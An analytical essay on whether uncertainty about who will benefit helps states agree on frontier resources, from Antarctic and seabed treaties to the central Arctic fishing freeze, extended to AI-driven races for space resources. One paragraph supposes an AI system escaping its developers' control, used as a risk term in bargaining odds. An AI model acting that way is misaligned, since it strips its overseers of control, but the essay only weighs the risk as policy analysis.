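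The Arctic negotiators also had a warning from the Bering Sea, where a pocket of international waters known as the Donut Hole lies between the American and Russian zones. In the 1980s, fleets from several countries fished there for pollock. The annual catch exceeded a million tonnes at its peak but had almost vanished by 1992. The countries involved signed a convention in 1994, when few pollock were left, and the fishery has never reopened. David Balton, the American diplomat who chaired the Arctic talks, had written about that convention years earlier.

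This reasoning resembles the Antarctic parties' wish to have mining rules before a discovery, but the negotiators feared depletion more than a dispute over who would benefit. The parties' roles were already fairly clear. The coastal states stood to lose if foreign ships caught fish that also lived in coastal waters, while China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union had the long-distance fleets that might have caught them. Because the value of the fish was uncertain, those four gave up little they could count on by agreeing. The gain from avoiding harm explains the rest of the bargain better than insurance does, because the parties already knew which of them were coastal states.

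### A freeze with a date on it

The agreement lasts for an initial 16 years, until June 2037. It then continues for five years at a time unless a party objects, either at the last meeting before the term ends or in writing at least six months before the term ends. A single objection ends the agreement for everyone. A party can withdraw at any time with six months' notice, and the others remain bound.

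The right to withdraw makes the 16-year term less binding than it sounds. A government that wanted to send in its fleet could leave lawfully within half a year, but it would have to act alone and openly while the other nine parties were still not fishing. An objection in 2037 would be easier to defend, since the government could present it as letting a temporary measure expire. Like other exit clauses, the right to withdraw makes the agreement easier to sign but may end the protection when the other parties most need it.

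The parties also promised a joint programme of research and monitoring, with shared data, to find out whether the area has fish that ships could harvest sustainably. If all ten parties receive the same survey results, none can learn privately that it would benefit. But if the programme finds a large stock, it will end everyone's uncertainty at about the same time.

The evidence so far suggests there is very little to catch. Pauline Snoeijs-Leijonmalm and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* in 2022 that an icebreaker expedition had found a layer of small fish and plankton across more than 3,000 kilometres of the Eurasian side of the ocean, and a few Atlantic cod, some of which had lived in Arctic waters for up to six years. There were far too few fish to support a fishery. But the expedition crossed only part of the area, and fish may move north as the water warms.

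In 2024 the parties adopted rules for exploratory fishing, which would let ships fish under strict conditions to assess commercial prospects. Russia has remained a party since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although Western institutes cut most of their scientific ties with Russian ones that year. The loss of those ties especially weakens the joint research, because Russia has the longest Arctic coastline. As of 2026, no party is known to have withdrawn, and none can block renewal for about another decade. Each party gives up almost nothing by staying in, because there is nothing yet worth catching.

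### What a discovery would ask of each side

The North Sea and Arctic agreements put the burden of a discovery on different states:

| Agreement | What it asks of the loser | What it asks of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| The 1965 boundaries | To leave the neighbour's oil alone | To stay on its own side |
| The clause on fields that cross the line | To accept a share based on what lies on its side | To seek an agreed plan and division of the proceeds |
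| The central Arctic agreement | To keep out a fleet that would have caught little anyway | To keep out a fleet that could have made a profit |

Suppose that a newly found resource is worth 100 units and that one state could take all of it. If the state obeys the agreement, it keeps all 100 units under a partition that puts the resource on its side, 50 under an equal sharing regime, and nothing under a freeze for as long as the freeze lasts. Norway's good conduct after Ekofisk is therefore almost no evidence of whether a state in its position would have handed over half the oil. Denmark's conduct is somewhat better evidence, since it shows that a state can accept a very unequal outcome under rules it agreed to before it knew the result. But Denmark had no easy way to take the oil, whereas the best-equipped fishing nation in the Arctic would only have to send its ships to take the fish.

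The Arctic rules also change who can decide whether the area opens to fishing. Until 2037, a party that would gain little from fishing can prevent the ten from opening the area by refusing its consent, unless the state with the most capable fleet is willing to withdraw. At the end of the term, that state can end the freeze for everyone with a single objection.

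## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Denmark kept to its North Sea boundary after drillers struck oil on the Norwegian side, while Australia and France refused an Antarctic mining convention although nobody had found anything to mine. Both outcomes suggest that whether agreements form and last depends on more than knowledge of the stakes.

In the table below, exploitation counts as feasible if someone could already have profited from the resource. The likely winner counts as known if the parties could tell who would gain most if there were no agreement. "Doubtful" marks a classification that another reader could reasonably reverse.

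| Agreement | Exploitation feasible? | Value known? | Likely winner known? | Agreement reached? | When conditions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica 1959 | No, for minerals | No | Doubtful: the United States led but could not exclude its rival | Yes | Held, with no major discovery |
| Antarctica 1988 | No | No | Doubtful: claimants knew their interests, but not where any oil lay | Adopted, never in force | Failed as environmental politics changed |
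| Antarctica 1991 | No | No | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes | No major discovery yet |
| Space 1967 | No | No | No, as between the superpowers | Yes | Held after the American Moon landing |
| Moon 1979 | No | No | Doubtful: spacefaring states as a group | In force without the leading space powers | One party left, and several states passed mining laws |
| Seabed 1982 | Doubtful: trials only | No | Yes, as a group: states with mining companies | Adopted, but few likely miners joined | Governments rewrote the terms in 1994 |
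| Seabed 1994 | No | No | Yes, the same group | Yes, without the United States | Members have complied so far |
| Fur seals 1911 | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Held while the herd recovered, ended in 1941 |
| Svalbard 1920 | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful: probably Norway | Yes | Held, but parties dispute its reach offshore |
| North Sea 1965 | Doubtful: drilling was about to start | No | No | Yes | Held after the discovery of Ekofisk |
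| Central Arctic 2018 | No | No | Doubtful: the parties knew the fleets, not the fish | Yes | No valuable stock found yet |

### Necessary, helpful or neither

The fur seal convention is the best evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that uncertainty about the winner is necessary. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (2000), in *Is Distributive Justice a Necessary Condition for a High Level of Regime Robustness?*, describe two legitimate ways to defend a claim of this kind against a counterexample. The first is to argue that the counterexample was measured wrongly, which is difficult for the 1911 convention unless doubt about future harvests counts as doubt about the winner. The second is to narrow the claim, for instance to resources that nobody has yet exploited. This would exclude the seals and Svalbard, because sealers and coal companies were already at work. But the narrower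 claim is harder to test, since nearly every unexploited frontier leaves some doubt about its value and about who would win.

The 1994 seabed agreement looks like a second counterexample. It is weaker because those likely to mine the seabed won back most of what they wanted, whereas the United States gave up nearly a third of its sealskins.

The Moon Agreement is the best evidence that agreement does not follow simply because mining is infeasible. The 1988 Antarctic convention also failed while mining was infeasible, although its parties had adopted a text.

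The table gives almost no support to the weaker claim that uncertainty helps. States agreed in both cases where it was clearly unknown who would benefit, space in 1967 and the North Sea in 1965. They agreed in two of the three cases where it was clearly known, if the 1982 seabed convention counts as a failure. The apparent small advantage of uncertainty disappears if the Antarctic negotiators of 1988 also count as not knowing who would benefit, since the rate of agreement is then two out of three in both groups.

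None of the agreements in the table unravelled because a newly revealed winner abandoned it. The North Sea boundary is the clearest case of an agreement surviving a discovery, but Norway lost nothing by keeping it. After the Moon landing, the United States gave up only a territorial claim for which it had little use. The cases therefore include no state that had just pulled ahead and then either kept an agreement that seriously harmed its interests or broke one to avoid such harm.

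### What comparative studies have found

Young made the strongest version of the argument. According to *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a review of research on regimes by Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), he proposed that bargaining over a new regime can succeed only if imperfect information keeps a veil of uncertainty in place. He reasoned that states which cannot tell how the gains will be divided will argue less about shares and work harder on increasing the total. He thought this especially important because every party usually has to consent.

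Young and Gail Osherenko tested this and other hypotheses in *Polar Politics* (1993), a study of environmental and resource problems in the Arctic. Hasenclever and colleagues count six case studies, including one on Arctic haze, a form of air pollution for which states had created no regime. In their review, they report contrary evidence for only two hypotheses, each in a single case. They do not identify the two, so their summary does not show whether the veil of uncertainty hypothesis was one of them.

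Even a favourable finding would be hard to interpret. The cases included the fur seal convention, where doubt about the future size of the herd would satisfy Young's broad definition of the veil. The convention could therefore meet his condition and still be a counterexample to the claim that agreement requires uncertainty about who will benefit. A study with only one failure also has little chance of showing what separates failures from successes.

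Young and Osherenko also observed that negotiators can create uncertainty through their choice of words. A simple formula is easy to accept partly because it leaves so much to be settled later. This fits the phrase "common heritage of mankind", which no government voted against in 1970, and the promise of equal access on Svalbard. In both cases the argument over shares resumed once someone wanted to use the resource.

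*Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries* reports the opposite, that uncertainty made quarrels over shares worse, but it concerns established industries within coastal states. Uncertainty may therefore encourage cooperation among parties with little invested and provoke disputes among those with a livelihood to protect, though nobody has tested this directly on frontiers.

Levy and colleagues expect the search for necessary conditions to prove "frustrating and relatively fruitless". States can arrive at a regime by several routes. Sometimes one dominant state supplies it, sometimes near equals work out a solution together without knowing the payoffs, and sometimes the parties strike a deal despite having a clear idea of what each option would bring. The 1911 convention took the third route, while the North Sea boundaries came closer to the second.

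### Why some regimes outlast a shock

*Justice, Equality, and the Robustness of International Regimes* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) defines a regime as robust if it can absorb an outside shock without becoming less effective, so one can judge robustness only after a shock. By this standard the central Arctic agreement and the Antarctic mining ban have not yet proved robust, however well they have worked. *The Evolving Geopolitics of Polar Regions* notes that, beyond the middle of the century, some experts expect the Antarctic ban to last and others expect a "resource race".

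In their later paper, Hasenclever and colleagues list several kinds of shock:

- a loss of trust between members
- a growing preference for quick gains
- the arrival of new players
- a shift in power
- a change in what major members want

If a technological leader emerged, power would shift, and a valuable discovery could change what a major member wants. A regime counts as highly robust if its members keep its principles and go on complying as before, and as brittle if it collapses.

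The North Sea boundaries score highly on this scale. The seabed regime is harder to place, because in 1994 governments kept the principle of common heritage but rewrote most of the rules that put it into practice. The fur seal convention survived the recovery of the herd but collapsed when relations between Japan and the United States broke down.

These scores cannot be compared directly, because some agreements are much easier to keep than others. Researchers distinguish coordination problems, in which the parties mainly need to settle on the same rule, from collaboration problems, in which each would gain by cheating while the others comply. A boundary is largely a coordination problem. Denmark would have preferred a different line, but it would have gained nothing from having no line. A fishing freeze is a collaboration problem, since a country gains most from sending in its fleet when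 the others stay away.

In a third kind of situation, one state is content without cooperation, and the others can win it over only with threats or promises. Michael Zürn, a co-author of Levy's survey, expects regimes to be least likely in this situation. A state that pulls far ahead could turn a collaboration problem into one of this kind, because it would no longer fear what its rivals might do. The island owners faced something similar with the sealing fleets in 1911 and paid for their cooperation.

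A team at the University of Tübingen examined thirteen issues, mostly between East and West before 1989. According to the 1996 review by Hasenclever and colleagues, the type of problem compared well with rival explanations. But all thirteen issues eventually produced a regime, so the study is better evidence of how easily states agree than of why they sometimes never do.

How a regime divides its gains may also affect whether it lasts. In their research design, Hasenclever and colleagues set out two main hypotheses: that regimes are more robust when members gain about equally, and that they are more robust when members regard the division as fair. They mention a third possibility, that a regime lasts if its benefits match the distribution of power. The North Sea case supports the fairness hypothesis over the equality one, because Denmark accepted a very unequal result from a rule it had supported.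 The 1994 concessions to likely seabed miners fit the third possibility better.

Fairness is probably not necessary either. In the later paper, Hasenclever and colleagues present the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a serious challenge to the view that only fair regimes can be highly robust.

There is also some evidence that regimes outlast the conditions in which they began. Levy and colleagues point out that world trade rules survived the relative decline of the United States, which had led their creation. Cooperation on the Baltic Sea continued when East-West relations worsened after 1979. They add that scholars know far less about how regimes decay.

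Neither example involves a state that had just gained a lead. The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles comes closer, because agencies in Washington later wanted to develop defences that would have violated it. Harald Müller, whose study the survey describes, found that the treaty helped officials who opposed such defences, because they could argue that a breach would endanger the whole regime and damage the country's reputation. The United States nevertheless withdrew in 2002, after the survey had appeared. A regime can thus delay a state that wants to use a new capability without stopping it permanently.

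Uncertainty also affects how long states bind themselves. Koremenos later analyzed a random sample of treaties statistically and found that limited terms and escape clauses were more common where states were less sure how an agreement would turn out. *Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries* cites a reviewer's suggestion that such flexibility may reduce the hard bargaining that Fearon expects over lasting agreements.

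The frontier agreements follow this pattern only in part. The central Arctic parties were unsure about the fish and chose a 16-year term. The parties to the seal convention also chose a fixed term, although they knew their roles, perhaps because they could not predict the harvest. But the North Sea boundaries have no expiry date, despite deep uncertainty about the oil. An oil company needs to know that its licence will still be valid when the field starts producing, so a temporary boundary would have been much less useful.

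### Low stakes, strong states and the cost of conflict

A government gives up little by sharing or freezing something it expects to be worth little. Low stakes help explain the Antarctic mining ban, the developing countries' concessions in 1994 and the Arctic fishing agreement. They do not explain why the leading space powers rejected the Moon Agreement even though lunar minerals had no practical value, or why the United States shared a seal harvest that was already worth money. They also don't fully explain the Antarctic ban, because the United States held out for a clearer way out of it.

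Another explanation is that the strongest state gets its way. In the boldest version, hegemonic stability theory, a dominant state creates a regime, which weakens as that state declines. The United States did propose the Antarctic Treaty, and its refusal to join the Moon Agreement and the 1982 seabed convention badly weakened both. But it had tried to stop sealing at sea since before the 1893 arbitration, and succeeded only when it agreed to pay. Australia and France, neither a superpower, blocked the minerals convention. The seabed regime has operated without the United States since 1994.

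Levy and colleagues likewise report little support for hegemonic stability in recent case studies, and suggest that rough equality among the parties might matter instead. In the frontier cases, a powerful state's opposition explains failures better than its support explains successes. Such explanations are circular if the state's preferences are inferred only from the outcome.

The cost of conflict explains more of the cases in the table than either of the other two factors. Governments feared chaos over claims in Antarctica, nuclear weapons in orbit, the loss of the seals and overfishing in the Arctic, and they could all gain by preventing these even if they knew who was ahead. The cost of conflict also explains some of the refusals. By 1979, the 1967 treaty already protected the superpowers from the most dangerous contests in space, so they had little conflict left to avoid.

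The wish to avoid a fight explains less in the case of the Antarctic minerals convention, whose parties feared a rush for minerals but still let the convention fail. States that want to avoid a fight may disagree about which rule would prevent it. A licensing system or a ban could have stopped a rush, and the Antarctic parties moved from licensing to a ban within three years. On Svalbard, disputes over coal before the First World War had not been damaging enough to bring agreement.

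Uncertainty can still add to these motives. It probably did in 1967, when each superpower had some reason to fear that the other would reach the Moon first. It may have mattered most in the North Sea, where Britain might have fought for a better line if it had known what lay along it. Critics within the British government later wished it had fought for one.

### How far eleven rows can go

The eleven agreements cover only seven frontiers, and several of the agreements are connected. Largely the same governments negotiated all three Antarctic agreements. The drafters of the Moon Agreement borrowed its central principle from the seabed talks, and the United States took part in nearly every negotiation. A change in the US government's attitude could therefore affect several agreements at once.

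Infeasibility and ignorance of value also occur together in almost every row. Only the fur seal row has a feasible harvest whose value was at least roughly known, so comparing the rows cannot separate the effects of the two conditions. The coding of the likely winner is doubtful in six rows. Hindsight may have influenced it, because a state that did well tends to look like the obvious favourite afterwards.

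The choice of cases hardly affects the refutation of the strongest claim, but it makes the cases almost useless for estimating how much uncertainty helps or how often agreements break down.

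## Whether gaps in AI capability would reveal the winner early

Advanced AI could suddenly put one state far ahead of the others, and that state would have to decide whether to keep an agreement that works against its interests. None of the frontier cases includes a state in that position. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that the start of an intelligence explosion may be "the last period of shared ignorance" about some long-lasting outcomes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. For space, this holds only if a lead in AI determines who takes the resources, and if governments can tell who that will be before anyone has taken them.

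### From better AI to the resources of space

The argument runs through five steps:

| Step | What it needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One country leads in AI | Better models, and enough chips to run many copies of them | Rivals copy the methods or catch up |
| The lead speeds up AI research | AI that can do most of the research itself | Experiments need scarce computing power, and good ideas get harder to find |
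| Better AI speeds up industry | Robots, factories and energy that AI can direct and multiply | Machines take time to build, or other countries build them |
| Industry makes space cheap to use | Reusable rockets, then factories that run on materials found in space | Nobody has built such factories, and rivals can attack launch sites |
| The leader can take most of the resources, and others know it | A large advantage in arriving first | Each country may get a share in line with its economy |

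AI research could accelerate because developers can put each new system to work on the next one. Progress speeds up if software efficiency doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles, and slows down if it doubles less than once. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated the number of doublings at about 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), but their range of 0.4 to 3.6 allows either outcome. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that fully automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten.

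The industrial step depends on a similar loop. With AGI and capable robots, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), growth of this kind follows the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the speed. Suppose two countries start with 60 and 40 units of output, do not trade, and grow with k at 0.001 a year. After ten years they have 150 and 67 units, and the larger one's share has risen from 60 to 69 per cent. After fifteen years it has 600 of 700 units, or 86 per cent. If both had grown at the same constant percentage rate, its share would have stayed at 60. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a period before physical limits take over. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not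 expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded with each other, their bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. It thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. A quarter cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to other output, now about 1 to 3, by eight gives 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

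A leader would still depend on imports, especially for making chips. In Forethought's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, so a country that produced over half of world output would still do so. The leader could also reduce trade gradually and grow a little more slowly for a while. If economies were doubling every year or faster, that would be a small sacrifice for dominance.

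### Why the last steps are the least certain

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect much of the rest would have a far larger economy than any that stayed on the ground. It would first need rockets to put the equipment in space. Notes to a November 2026 podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter suggest that SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its large new rocket, Starship, is flying. They list other advantages for whoever starts first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to test and improve designs, and the use of material already in space.

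The same notes describe how rivals might resist by jamming, hacking, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. They also raise the question of whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth. If it could, the leader in AI or manufacturing would not necessarily win in space, and each government might have reason to think it was the most likely winner.

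Launch capacity measures only the ability to leave the Earth. Mining an asteroid and building factories from its metal require machines that do not exist yet. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but rarely work out how difficult particular technologies are. It gives the example of Dyson spheres, which are vast collections of solar panels around a star. Until someone does that work, a confident forecast about who will industrialize the solar system has little support for this step.

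Even a country with the machines to claim resources in space might not take them all. If it produces 60 per cent of world output, it might get 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if other countries foresee what would happen if it took more. Forethought leaves open whether arriving first would let it take more than 90 per cent. If shares followed the size of economies, space would preserve an existing lead but not create one. A country with 90 per cent of world output could claim 90 per cent of the solar system's resources before its rivals had copied its technology, which would make its temporary lead permanent.

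The veil of uncertainty in Forethought's bargaining model depends on the assumption that one power gets nearly everything. If each power instead expected a share in proportion to its economy, both would know roughly what they would get, and neither would need much insurance.

### How large the gaps are, and between whom

American companies overtake one another in AI, but in recent years the frontier has stayed in the United States. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported in January 2026 that every model to lead its capabilities index since 2023 had come from an American developer. The best Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lagged by about three months on average. That figure includes American open models, such as Meta's,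 so it does not measure how far China trails. Both estimates are old for a field that changes within months.

Computing power is more lopsided. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in its dataset and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the true shares could differ. If AI does most AI research, a country with five times the chips could run about five times as many AI researchers of the same quality. This advantage would last longer than a software lead of a few months.

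Semafor wrote in June 2026 that the United States held "a decisive advantage" in space because China had not yet developed a reusable rocket. It added that Chinese AI laboratories had turned from cutting-edge to low-cost technology. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* finds it unlikely but not impossible that China will overtake the United States on a measure of annual launches.

Most of this American lead belongs to companies. Wain-Williams, writing for a Chinese business school, describes the American launch industry as extraordinarily concentrated in SpaceX. SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a value of $1.77 trillion and also owns the AI developer xAI. China, by contrast, has more launch capacity than demand. The two leads could become more closely connected if companies moved AI computing into orbit, where solar panels get stronger and steadier sunlight. Forethought's *Will We Really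 Put Data Centers in Space?* quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, predicting that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. His forecast is weak evidence because he would profit from the launches.

A company's lead helps its home state only if the state can direct the company or share in the proceeds. American AI companies compete to sell their services abroad, and each sale may help another country catch up. The US government would have to forbid profitable business to keep the lead at home. It has shown some willingness to do so. Semafor reports that the White House limited exports by the AI developer Anthropic because of concern about Chinese access. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a paper from Cambridge's Bennett School that compares SpaceX with the chartered companies of the colonial era, argues that rivalry makes governments support their dominant space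 companies instead of regulating them. A government that depends on one launch company may be unable to fully control it.

Forethought considers the extreme case of a single company outgrowing the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than everyone else, whose stock is about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion of machines that copied themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates that physical capital would at first double about once a year. At that rate, the same growth would take almost nine years, and rivals would have plenty of time to build comparable AI. Forethought later became somewhat less doubtful that a company could outgrow the world, because an intelligence explosion in software might come first and speed up the machines' growth. It still considers a company less likely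 than a country to succeed.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Much of the argument depends on AI accelerating its own development, and the controlled evidence for this is poor. In early 2025 METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in projects they knew well and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. This is a reason to distrust developers' reports of their own productivity.

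But newer tools have long since replaced the ones the experiment tested. In February 2026 METR described a follow-up that suggested a speed-up, though METR did not trust the size of the estimate, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The original result therefore does not show that AI slows research today. Neither experiment measured research progress directly, and a laboratory can write code much faster but still wait just as long for its chips to finish an experiment.

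AI can also improve faster for reasons other than AI doing the research. James Tillman, in *ForeWord*, attributes part of the recent acceleration to test-time scaling, which means giving a model more computing power while it works on a task. Human researchers could have achieved this without AI's help, so faster progress alone does not prove that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

Tillman does describe how it could start. Early reasoning models stopped benefiting from extra computing power once they had used about as much on a task as they had used per task in training. Some newer ones, he argues, keep improving far beyond that point. A company could then use an enormous amount of computing power on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI, without having trained its model on many problems that large. This would favour whoever had the most chips.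 Outsiders would also struggle to notice, because they do not know how much computing power the company used per task in training. A rival that tested the model with little computing power could badly underestimate it.

### How a few months could become decisive

The value of a head start depends on how fast industry grows. If two countries follow the same path and one starts seven months earlier, its industry will be larger by a factor of 2^(7/d), where d is the doubling time in months. That factor is about 1.5 if industry doubles every year, which is a serious advantage but hardly domination, and 128 if it doubles every month. The same lead in AI could therefore settle a contest or leave it open, and a government would need to forecast how fast industry will grow to know which.

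Rivals may also find it harder to copy the leader as AI takes over the research. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argues that once AI systems do the research, no human employee will know the important secrets and no human spy will be able to join the team. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. This argument is untested and depends on the leader's AI systems keeping secrets reliably.

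Long before anyone reaches an asteroid, a government that expects to have vastly better AI in 2030 could conclude that it will probably win the contest to mine one. Because governments bargain based on what they believe, an imagined lead can raise their demands as much as a real one.

American views of the US position in space are currently mixed. Semafor described that position confidently, but USCC's *The Final Frontier* (2025) warned that losing leadership in space would threaten American security and technological dominance. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, thus treated the lead as something the United States had and could lose. Delian Asparouhov, who founded a company that wants to make drugs in orbit, told Semafor that whoever masters business in low Earth orbit "basically wins the rest of the solar system", and that he did not want China to do it first.

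People who think this way expect one winner but are not sure who it will be. According to the insurance argument, this is the best time for a bargain. But the US government responded to its fear of China on the deep seabed by trying to get ahead, and it may do the same in space.

### What could keep both sides guessing

An early lead in AI reveals the winner only if the leader pulls ahead faster than others can copy its advances. A seven-month lead is short compared with the time it takes to build a chip factory, let alone an industry in space. If progress continues at an ordinary pace, the country that is behind will have today's best AI long before either country can mine an asteroid, and the order may have changed several times by then.

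Forethought thinks copying is the strongest objection to its argument. Competitors can learn that a method works from the announcement of a new kind of model, train their own systems on the outputs of a model that a company sells, and take apart chips and robots. Suppose that workers in Germany use American AI to learn how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so this may be the quickest way to make money from the AI. But the new robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation, and the United States would own only part of the resulting industry despite leading in AI.

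The leading country may also need its allies for years. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* describes a bargain in which middle powers supply chips in return for access to the best AI. The middle powers would worry that the United States might stop needing them once it had superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Until then, its lead depends partly on countries that could withhold their chips.

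Secrecy can preserve uncertainty about who will benefit by hiding how far ahead a country is, but the uncertainty may not be shared. If a laboratory conceals a breakthrough from a rival country, its own government may still know about it. That government then has a reason to hold out for better terms, and its rival cannot tell whether a refusal reflects a real lead or a bluff. This makes a bargain harder to reach than when both sides are uncertain.

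Developers might also lose control of their AI systems, and this risk favours an agreement to the extent that the agreement makes AI development safer, for instance by ending the rush. Suppose one power has a 97 per cent chance of winning the race but a 10 per cent chance that its AI will escape its control and leave it with almost nothing. Its chance of ending up with the prize is then about 87 per cent, which in Forethought's model would be low enough for it to accept half the prize under an agreement that removes the danger. If its AI is just as likely to escape under the agreement, the risk reduces the value of half the prize and of the whole prize by the same proportion, and the power refuses, as it would if there were no risk.

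### What 60, 90 and 97 per cent would change

In Forethought's model, a favourite accepts an even split of the 10,000 units while its chance of winning is at most about 0.925. Suppose that both governments agree on the odds and that the United States is the favourite:

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US accepts | Most it would leave for China | Does it accept an even split? | US share if they divide the surplus equally |
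|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 251 | 9,749 | Yes | 5,106 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 | Yes | 6,989 |
| 97% | 7,586 | 2,414 | No | 8,792 |

These figures and those below are new calculations from Forethought's formulas. The last seven percentage points of confidence raise the minimum the United States would accept by about 3,600 units, nearly as much as the previous thirty points do. A government can therefore be fairly confident for a long time and still accept equal terms, then reject them after one more convincing piece of news. At 97 per cent, a deal remains possible, but China would get less than a quarter.

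The percentages are chances of winning the resources of space, and a government that is 97 per cent sure of winning in AI may be much less sure of winning those resources. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the lead in AI will decide the contest for space, and that otherwise its chance of winning is 50 per cent. Its overall chance is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 83 per cent, and it would still accept half of the resources. It would refuse only if it thought there was more than a 90 per cent chance that the lead in AI would decide the contest.

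Even odds may understate the American position, given the US lead in space launches. If the United States had an 80 per cent chance of winning even when AI was not decisive, it would refuse an even split once it thought AI was about 74 per cent likely to be decisive. Doubts about factories in space, copying and resistance by rivals can therefore keep an even split acceptable after the AI contest looks settled, but less so when the AI leader is also ahead in other ways.

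All of this assumes that governments greatly fear losing. A government that valued every unit of benefit equally and had a 60 per cent chance of winning would already refuse an even split.

### A known winner and an unknown prize

AI could settle who would win while nobody knows what the resources of space are worth. Even then, their value could affect whether the favourite shares them. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of a small frontier, each power keeps its home economy whatever happens. That economy is worth 1 unit, and both powers still value resources logarithmically:

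| Value of space resources, in multiples of one home economy | Highest chance of winning at which the favourite accepts half |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 billion | 97% |

For a government that values resources this way, half of an immense prize is almost as good as all of it, so even a strong favourite prefers a guaranteed half to a small risk of getting nothing. If space is worth only as much as the government's home economy, losing matters less, and a government with a 60 per cent chance of winning already wants more than half. Rich states competing for a stretch of seabed therefore had little to gain from insurance, but it could matter a great deal to them in space if they believed the largest estimates.

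Governments show little sign of valuing space that highly. The factor of a billion comes from a calculation about sunlight, and officials planning for the next decade have more reason to think about satellites and lunar ice. They may undervalue space so much that they see no need to insure themselves against losing it. A low estimate can also make an agreement easier to reach, as it probably did with the Antarctic mining ban. But that advantage would disappear when the estimate rose, and by then the winner might be obvious.

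There are few historical examples of states knowing who would benefit most from a resource before they knew what it was worth. Norway and Denmark knew neither in 1965, and later learned both from a single discovery. The closest parallels are the Moon Agreement and the 1982 seabed convention, when governments could guess which group of states would do well but not what the resources were worth. The likely winners mostly stayed out of both agreements. These cases are only partly relevant, because the likely winners were a group of states with moderate advantages, and none could have permanently kept other states away from the resources.

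At those frontiers, governments also had some control over when they learned more, because they could delay surveys or freeze exploration, as the Antarctic parties did. An AI lead would reveal the likely winner without any prospecting in space, and governments have many stronger reasons to keep developing AI. The time left for an agreement between equals could therefore run out before anyone prospects an asteroid.

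## Whether an early bargain would survive a clear AI leader

A state that is sure of winning has little selfish reason to keep an earlier promise to share. Forethought accepts this objection and considers several ways around it. Some would stop either side from getting so far ahead, and others would remove the winner's power to decide whether to break the agreement. Forethought isn't sure that such a deal is possible but is more hopeful than not, and notes that states could combine these methods.

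### Balanced growth and small retaliation

The two powers could agree to grow in proportion to each other, so that neither gets far ahead. If one expanded too fast or seized extra resources, the other would retaliate on a similar scale. Each government would then face many small temptations to cheat instead of a single large one, and would weigh the gain from each breach against the future cooperation it would lose.

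Suppose, with invented figures, that the agreement is worth 10 units a year to each power. A breach would bring one of them 15 extra units now, but retaliation would then cut its income to 6 units a year for good. If it values each year at 90 per cent of the year before, the lost income is worth 36 units today, so it keeps the agreement. If it values each year at only 75 per cent of the year before, the loss is worth 12 units, so it cheats. Now suppose that a breach might also put the more patient power, the one that uses 90 per cent, beyond retaliation, and that this outcome would be worth 500 units more to it than keeping the agreement. It will then cheat if the chance of that outcome exceeds about 4 per cent.

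The arrangement therefore works only if no single step can be decisive and each side can observe the other's capabilities. Soviet and American arms treaties relied on satellites and on-site inspections to check capabilities. Until the United States left it in 2002, the 1972 treaty on missile defences made a first move less attractive by keeping both countries vulnerable. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed something similar for AI, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter a bid for dominance by threatening to disable the AI project behind it.

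Inspections would have to be frequent. If both powers are allowed to double their industrial capacity every year and one secretly doubles its own every six months, the cheater's capacity will be about 6 per cent larger than the other's after a month and twice as large after a year.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check limits on AI. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and developers would have to show inspectors a training record that accounts for each snapshot. Governments would track chips so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

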